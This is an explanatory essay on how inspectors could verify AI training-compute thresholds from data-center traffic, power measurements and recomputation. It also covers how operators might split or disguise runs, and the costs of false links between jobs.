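| Operations | Rule | Time for 1,024 accelerators to reach it | Accelerators needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: approval required | 6.8 hours | 4 |
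| 10²³ | EU: sign of a general-purpose model | 2.8 days | about 32 |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: banned | 28 days | about 320 |
| 10²⁵ | EU: presumed systemic risk | 283 days | about 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | California, New York, Illinois | 7.7 years | about 32,000 |

A rough count is enough when the job is far from the threshold. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at 60 percent utilization, 1,024 accelerators would need 2.6 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector enforcing that limit could ignore the job. Under the draft treaty, the same job would be close to the ban's threshold after a month, so an error in *a* or an untapped rail could change the inspector's conclusion.

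The number of accelerators worth looking for also changes over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 two years later. If a rule aims to stop a particular capability, its threshold has to fall, and the inspector has to accurately count the accelerators in smaller jobs.

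### What the traffic cannot check

Several inputs to the estimate have to come from somewhere other than the taps:

- The type of chip. An older A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the inspector has to examine the servers.
- The number format. Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format in use when several programs share a GPU, which may overestimate the total.
- The utilization. Taps can time a training step but can't show how many operations the accelerators completed during it.
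- The work itself. An accelerator that only relays data looks busy on the network, while one that does extra work without communicating looks idle.
- The computation that counts. The EU includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Illinois adds material modifications of an earlier model to the original run, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Neither total can come from a single job, so the inspector has to add up several.

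Uncertainty about utilization alone can make the estimate too imprecise for some legal purposes. If utilization could be anywhere between 20 and 60 percent, an estimate based on 40 percent could be off by half its value in either direction. The EU's guidelines call for developers' own estimates to be accurate within 30 percent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

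The operator's declarations can tighten the estimate. Erben and colleagues also calculate a run's computation as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (the fragments of text the model processes). They report that this method and the hardware formula typically agree and differ by at most a factor of two. For the job of 1,024 accelerators, 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations would correspond to a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens. An operator who declared a quarter of that computation would have to explain the gap. The inspector could also compare the declared parameter count with the size inferred from the ring traffic, which doesn't depend on the utilization or the type of chip.

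## One large run or many small jobs

Under the previous section's assumptions, 1,024 accelerators running for 30 days perform about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten such jobs running at the same time perform 1.06 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU's systemic-risk threshold. That threshold applies to each model separately, so an inspector has to know whether the ten jobs contribute to the same model.

Ten jobs of 10²⁴ operations each may be ten separate products, none of which comes near the threshold. They may be one parameter search, in which a developer trains the same model ten times with different settings and keeps the best version. That version took 10²⁴ operations, but the whole search took 10²⁵, and the rule has to specify which figure counts. Or they may be one run of 10²⁵ operations, in which each job trains its own copy of a single model on a tenth of the data and the jobs occasionally combine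 their results.

In all three cases, the grouping methods described so far could correctly report ten jobs of 1,024 accelerators. To decide whether to add the jobs together, the inspector has to look for links between them.

### Evidence that links separate jobs

The plainest evidence that the ten jobs are one run is direct traffic between them. If they combined their gradients at every step, the traffic between them would be heavy, and the reconstruction would already have grouped them into one job of 10,240 accelerators. Any remaining traffic between them must be light or rare.

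Common step timing also points to one run, but drift doesn't rule one out, because the parts of an asynchronous run drift too.

Jobs can also exchange results through storage, with each one saving its update for the others to read. Regular writes of equal size are weak evidence of this, since ten copies of the same model in a parameter search also save checkpoints of the same size, often on the same schedule. The volume of reads is stronger evidence. If a job trains a dense model with a trillion parameters and performs 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, it can process about 177 billion tokens. At 17 bits per token, that is roughly 375 gigabytes of text, or about 12 gigabytes a day, so a job that reads 2 terabytes a day is probably loading parameters.

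One job may start from another's output. The inspector would see a large write as the first job ends and a read of similar size as the next one begins. The two jobs could be parts of a single run, but the second could also be fine-tuning a finished model, which developers routinely do to make several products from it.

The inspector should add up the operations of all the jobs that feed results into the same finished model, and leave out jobs that only share its starting point. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ operations on a base model and then 5 × 10²³ on each of ten products made from it. The eleven jobs total 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, but each product took only 8.5 × 10²⁴, including the base model's training.

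| Evidence | Ten products | One parameter search | One run that combines results daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct traffic between jobs | No | No | Yes, unless it goes through storage |
| Steps stay aligned | No | Not for long | Not necessarily |
| Regular writes of equal size | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Regular reads of other jobs' output | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Same starting parameters | If they share a base model | Often | Yes |

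Only regular exchange separates the last column clearly from the other two, and an inspector can easily miss it.

### Why daily and weekly graphs matter

A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes. If a job sends out one full copy a day, its average rate is

2 × 10¹² × 8 / 86,400 ≈ 185 million bits per second

Averaged over the day, the exchange uses less than a two-thousandth of the capacity of a single 400-gigabit NIC, and the job has 1,024 of them. That average is 1.4 megabytes per accelerator per minute. The volume threshold in the earlier example, ten sampled packets or about 410 megabytes a minute, is about 300 times higher.

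If the job sends the whole copy in one burst, each accelerator transfers about 2 gigabytes. A tap that keeps one packet in 10,000 would collect about 48 samples, enough for the link to appear in that minute's graph but not in the day's other 1,439. If the job sends the copy gradually, the link does not appear in any minute's graph.

A longer window solves this, but it can merge unrelated jobs that use the same accelerators at different times. The inspector can avoid that by using minute graphs to find the jobs, then building a daily graph in which each point is a job instead of an accelerator. Grouping the traffic by job also adds up the faint traffic of all 1,024 accelerators. The table gives the expected number of samples if the exchange is spread evenly and each accelerator sends to one partner. The stray link is the earlier example of two accelerators that exchange 100 packets a minute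 for some unrelated purpose.

| Window | One pair of accelerators | The whole job | One stray link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | 0.03 | 34 | 0.01 |
| Day | 48 | 49,000 | 14 |
| Week | 330 | 340,000 | 100 |

Weekly graphs also show repeated transfers, which an inspector who keeps only one day of records can't see. A single 2-terabyte transfer could be a backup or a customer moving data, but seven of the same size at the same interval are much harder to explain that way.

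### Low-communication training

Some developers split runs into loosely connected parts for ordinary reasons, such as limited power at one site. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that the largest runs already draw well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to supply at a single site. Developers used several data centers to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. The paper distinguishes such distributed training, which one organization coordinates, from decentralized training, in which volunteers contribute computing power without a central coordinator.

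Both can use a family of methods based on DiLoCo, which Google researchers developed. Each group of accelerators, called a learner, holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps. The learners then compare their parameters with the version they started from and average the changes:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of learners and θ_m is learner m's parameters. An optimizer applies the average change to the shared model, and every learner continues from the result. Exchanging data every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H.

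Scher and Thiergart review how rarely a training run can exchange data. A model with 150 million parameters trained about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary data parallelism. At 1.1 billion parameters, quality was slightly lower with 125 steps between exchanges and worse with 500. If a step takes 30 seconds, 500 steps last about four hours, so a graph of one day's traffic would contain several exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters trained over the internet, exchanged data every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues.

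Larger models have followed. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over ordinary internet links, joining and leaving as they wished. Its benchmark scores were broadly competitive with those of centrally trained models of similar size. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the training method, gives the training data as a trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 4 × 10²³ operations, well within the range where the draft treaty would require approval.

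In the same paper's example of exchange through storage, each participant uploaded compressed updates to its own storage space at a cloud provider, and the others downloaded them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, an exchange took 12 seconds on average, and the test machine never exceeded 500 megabits per second. The machine therefore moved at most about 750 megabytes per exchange, less than 5 percent of the uncompressed model's 16 gigabytes. At that ratio, the exchange in our trillion-parameter example would shrink from 2 terabytes to under 100 gigabytes, which would produce fewer than 2,300 samples for the whole job. The exchange would still be clear on a job-level graph, but a pair of accelerators would produce only about two samples.

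### A run whose parts don't wait for each other

Google's newest version of the method makes the boundary between jobs even less clear. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. It is designed to keep one broken chip from halting a whole run. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight decoupled learners spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional data parallelism with software that quickly drops failed chips.

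The learners send pieces of their parameters to a central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, merges the pieces and returns the result. The learners don't exchange data with each other. The syncer doesn't wait for every learner, and no learner waits for the syncer. In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the slowest learners were 18 percent behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10 percent of random variation. An inspector using the drift test would classify these learners as separate jobs.

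An inspector looking for hubs could make a similar mistake, because in the traffic graph the syncer looks like a storage server that several jobs use. The earlier section on noisy graphs suggests removing storage servers, but removing the syncer would remove the only regular link between the learners. Before removing a supposed storage server, the inspector should check whether it sends each job about as much data as it receives from that job throughout the run.

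The transfers also follow a recognizable cycle. Douillard and colleagues divide the model into 24 pieces and send one per step, so the cycle takes 24 steps, or 12 minutes at 30 seconds per step. Most pieces are about the same size, but the piece containing the embedding table was much larger in the models they measured. An inspector could look for jobs that send an unusually large piece to the same machine every 12 minutes. Nobody appears to have tested this on tapped traffic.

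Direct traffic between learners appears only after a long failure, when a restarted learner copies the model and its optimizer data from a healthy one. That transfer is about three times the size of the model, or 6 terabytes for a trillion parameters. An inspector may therefore see two jobs exchange nothing for weeks and then make one very large transfer.

The syncer's location also matters. The learners copy each updated model into their servers' main memory and send the pieces over the data-center network. If that is the frontend network, taps on the backend will miss the exchange. The learners can also be in different cities. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across the United States, at about the same speed as with all eight in one data center. Ordinary data parallelism was more than ten times slower over the same connections. The researchers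 call this comparison somewhat contrived, because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for data parallelism.

The number of accelerators can change too. In another test, the run started with four learners and at times used spare capacity to expand to up to 16. An inspector has to add up accelerator-hours for such a run, since no single value of N describes it.

Training that uses these methods is clearly still one run, because all the learners contribute to one model and their operations belong together. An operator with nothing to hide can report it that way. The only difficulty is proving it when an operator claims otherwise.

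### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the definition is less clear. Suppose a developer uses 1,024 accelerators as trainers and 9,216 as rollout workers, which generate the answers that the trainers learn from. If all of them run at the same utilization, the total over 30 days is again 1.06 × 10²⁵. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, so an inspector who counted only the trainers would miss nine-tenths of that total.

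Some rollout workers may also answer customers' questions using the same parameters. The inspector then has to decide how much of their work counts as training. This question may become more important. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the cost of future training could be inference that produces data for a model to learn from.

The direction and frequency of traffic can help distinguish rollout workers from copies of the model that only serve customers. The trainers send rollout workers new parameters after every few steps, while a serving copy may keep the same parameters for weeks. The rollout workers send back text, which is much smaller than the parameters. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 accelerators generating text with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, send a total of about 17 kilobytes per second. At that rate, 9,216 accelerators would return about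 106 gigabytes a day. If a rollout worker regularly receives parameters from the trainers and sends text back, an inspector could group it with them and ask the operator to account for any customers it also serves.

### An operator who divides work on purpose

Scher and Thiergart rate the number of accelerators in a workload as a low-feasibility signal for verifying agreements between states. Large training runs stand out because they use thousands of chips for many days. Most of a cloud provider's customers have no reason to coordinate, so an unusually large workload is a useful signal there. But a government that controls a data center is effectively its only customer, and can split one large workload into several that look harmless, run at the same time or one after another. Requiring cloud providers to identify their customers would not help, because the customer is the government being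 inspected.

Kryś and colleagues call splitting a large run into small jobs compute structuring, and Ansari compares it to breaking up a bank deposit to avoid anti-money-laundering checks. Both note that it is hard to detect across several cloud providers unless the providers share information.

This is a serious objection to a rule that counts the accelerators in each job. It is a weaker objection to searching for links between jobs, since the parts of a divided run still have to combine their results or pass them on. But low-communication training leaves less traffic for an inspector to find, and Kryś and colleagues expect that an operator could mask the rest. Traffic alone is therefore not enough for an inspection between rival states, and the inspector needs measures that work even when the links stay hidden.

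One option is to limit an operator's total computation instead of the size of each run, so that dividing the work would gain the operator nothing. The inspector could check such a limit with the chip-hour accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose. A building with 10,240 H100s could perform up to 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, using 8-bit arithmetic at 60 percent utilization. The operator would have to account for about 69 percent of that capacity to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, and 97 percent to rule out one of 10²⁴.

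Even an honest operator's declared total may not match the hardware's activity. Scher and Thiergart explain that training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. A limit on total computation would also restrict a company with ten legitimate products, which a limit on single runs was meant to avoid.

A less restrictive approach is to have the operator declare every job, including its accelerators, how it divides the model, and which other jobs it exchanges data with. Li and colleagues found that a job's configuration determines which accelerators communicate, so an inspector could predict each declared job's traffic and compare it with the traffic the taps record. If the operator declared ten separate products and the daily graph showed 2 terabytes passing between two of them, the operator would have to explain why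 the exchange was missing from the declaration, without the inspector having to prove what it was for.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

The inspector can also check declared jobs by rerunning parts of them. The operator saves copies of the model during training, and a data center that both sides trust reruns a short segment from one copy to see whether it reaches the next. Scher and Thiergart add that a declared new run should begin from random numbers that the inspector can reproduce. A job that secretly continued from another job's output would fail that check at its first step.

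Recomputation can also reveal a hidden exchange between jobs running at the same time. If a job received an update from another job during a segment, repeating the segment with only the declared data would give a different result. Suppose a 30-day job exchanged results once a day, and the inspector divided it into 720 one-hour segments. Only 30 segments would contain an exchange. The inspector would have to repeat about 70 segments chosen at random, a tenth of the job, for a 95 percent chance of including at least one exchange.

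Rerunning every job in a building would take a lot of computing, but the inspector can use the daily traffic graph to choose which segments to check. If the graph shows a large transfer at three o'clock, the inspector can rerun the hour of computing around it. Traffic evidence can be useful for this even when it is too weak to prove a link between jobs.

Repeating a segment exactly can be difficult because the results may depend on the order in which accelerators finish their work. Decoupled DiLoCo has this problem, since its syncer merges whichever learners respond in time. Douillard and colleagues log every exchange, which lets them reproduce the run bit for bit. They built the log for debugging, but an operator could also use it to show an inspector which learners belonged to which run.

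The trusted data center doesn't exist yet. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing one could take one to six years, because neither side can easily be sure that the other hasn't tampered with the chips.

### Evidence from power use

Measurements that don't depend on the network can catch falsely declared jobs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the current's normal pattern when the chip was idle or doing declared inference, then flagged anything that looked different, using no examples of training workloads.

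The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson contrasts this with classifiers that learn from examples of training. One of these, by Rahman and Tajdari, detected only 43 percent of training disguised in a way that its examples did not include.

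The experiment used one chip and a small model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not adapted to the detector. It also produced only one false alarm, which is too few to estimate the true rate well. If the observed rate held for every chip, a building with 10,240 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the inspector would have to look for alarms across many chips working on the same job. Inspectors would also have to supervise the recording of permitted work closely, because Kimpson found that if it included training, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work.

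Power measurements are most useful for checking a claim that a group of accelerators was only serving a model. They can't show whether ten declared training jobs were parts of a single run, because all ten would look like training either way.

### Limiting traffic between groups

An operator could also agree to a low limit on traffic between groups of accelerators. This would make large divided runs impractical, so an inspector would not have to find them. Scher and Thiergart give an example with groups of 128 H100s. When training Llama 3.1 405B with ordinary data parallelism, each group has to send and receive about 131 gigabytes per second. A group that answers text requests needs at most about 85 kilobytes per second, or 1.5 million times less.

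The researchers then assumed that better training methods could reduce the exchange 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second, which is still about 150 times what text requires. They suggest an illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second in each direction. Our example jobs, which send out 2 terabytes a day, would exceed it 23-fold.

Loading the 405-billion-parameter model at that speed would take 75 days, so the operator would need brief periods of fast access, for example once every 48 hours. The limit could also prevent image and video generation, and it would not stop a training method that consists mostly of inference. It would suit accelerators declared for serving text, but permitted training across several groups would need an exemption.

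### How false links join unrelated jobs

However the inspector searches for links, some will be false, and a large data center offers many chances for error. The cloud that Liu and colleagues describe runs about 2,000 jobs at once. The number of pairs is

2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000

If the inspector's test wrongly links one pair in 2,000, it produces about 1,000 false links, and each job has one false link on average. Suppose each job has c false links on average. Starting from one job, the inspector finds c others, which lead to about c² more, and so on. The expected size of the group is

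1 + c + c² + c³ + … = 1 / (1 − c)

This stays small while c is below 1. Once c is above 1, each round of links adds more jobs than the last, and a single group grows to include much of the building. The table assumes that false links occur at random.

| False-link rate | False links | Links per job (c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 100 | 0.1 | A typical job's group has 1.1 members |
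| 1 in 4,000 | 500 | 0.5 | About 2 members |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | Large groups start to form |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | One group of about 1,590 jobs |

A test that correctly rejects 99.9 percent of unrelated pairs would therefore merge four-fifths of the building's jobs into one supposed run. Slightly lowering the cut-off for a match can have the same effect. If the inspector uses the earlier comparison of step lengths over 100 steps and links any pair of jobs whose correlation is above 0.4, chance alone would produce about 40 false links, assuming the variations are random and independent. With a cut-off of 0.3, it would produce about 2,400, enough to join roughly 1,770 jobs into one supposed run.

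Requiring two kinds of evidence lowers the rate of false links. If each test wrongly links 1 percent of pairs and the errors are independent, both tests will wrongly link only one pair in 10,000. But errors often share a cause. The trials in a parameter search start together, take similar steps and save checkpoints of the same size, so several tests could link them. A storage server that 100 jobs use could also link all 100, so a test might fail even if its overall error rate is well below 1 in 2,000.

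The inspector can also use the pattern of links among jobs. A run split into ten jobs that all exchange results has 45 links between jobs. Even if the inspector detected only half of those links, the ten jobs would still form one connected group about 98 percent of the time. False links rarely form triangles, in which three jobs are all linked to each other. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, random errors would create 2,000 links but only about one triangle. Merging jobs only when they form triangles would remove nearly all the random errors. It would miss a run split into just two jobs, and it would not help when the errors share a cause.

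### What a wrong answer costs

If an inspector misses a link, a prohibited run may finish with the inspector's approval. Other states may then limit their own work because they believe everyone is complying, and if they learn of the run, they will be less likely to trust later inspections.

False links can make ten ordinary products look like a single run of 10²⁵ operations. The operator then has to prove that the products are not connected, possibly by opening code and training records to outsiders. At one working day per link, even the 100 false links in the first row of the table would take one inspector about five months to investigate. Honest operators who are often accused will also be less willing to cooperate.

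The balance depends on what happens after a finding. Under a law that only requires a developer to report large models, a false link may cause extra paperwork. Under a treaty that bans large runs, it could lead one government to accuse another. An inspector should therefore treat a link as a reason to ask a question, then repeat a sample of the work if the answer is unsatisfactory, and ask for access to code only if that fails too.

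### Commercial secrets in the traffic

Even without reading any data, someone with the job graph could learn a lot about a developer's business. Ring traffic indicates roughly how large a model is, and other patterns show whether it is a mixture-of-experts model and how engineers split it across chips. Daily and weekly graphs would also show when a run started, how often it failed, how many settings the developer tried and which products came from the same base model. On a rental platform, much of this information would belong to customers who had no part in the agreement.

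Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power among those who run it. One of their safeguards is to exempt smaller-scale work. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some futures a government might guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. A traffic graph is less sensitive than code, but the inspector collects it continuously rather than during occasional visits.

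The inspector can check the flow records without keeping them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes that the operator store the captured data and give the inspector only hashes, short codes that will no longer match the data if anyone alters it. The inspector can later request that randomly chosen records be sent to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has misreported 0.1 percent of all records, 3,200 requests have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

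That design covers traffic entering and leaving the building, but the same approach could work for flow records. Software inside the building would build the job graph and report to the inspector only which groups exceeded the size limit. The operator would keep the detailed records for as long as the inspector might need to challenge a result. Both sides would have to trust this software or be able to repeat its calculation on a sample.

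These safeguards become harder to maintain when a run can span several sites. Cloud providers would have to compare which addresses their customers communicate with and how much they send, which could expose each provider's customers to its competitors. *The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or lowering the size at which monitoring starts, if developers learn to train dangerous models across individually permitted clusters. The paper notes that smaller limits would make the tracking more intrusive. They would also make false links more dangerous. If a lower limit raised the number of monitored jobs from 2,000 to 20,000, there would be about 200 million pairs of jobs to compare, and unrelated jobs would start to merge at a false-link rate of 1 in 20,000.
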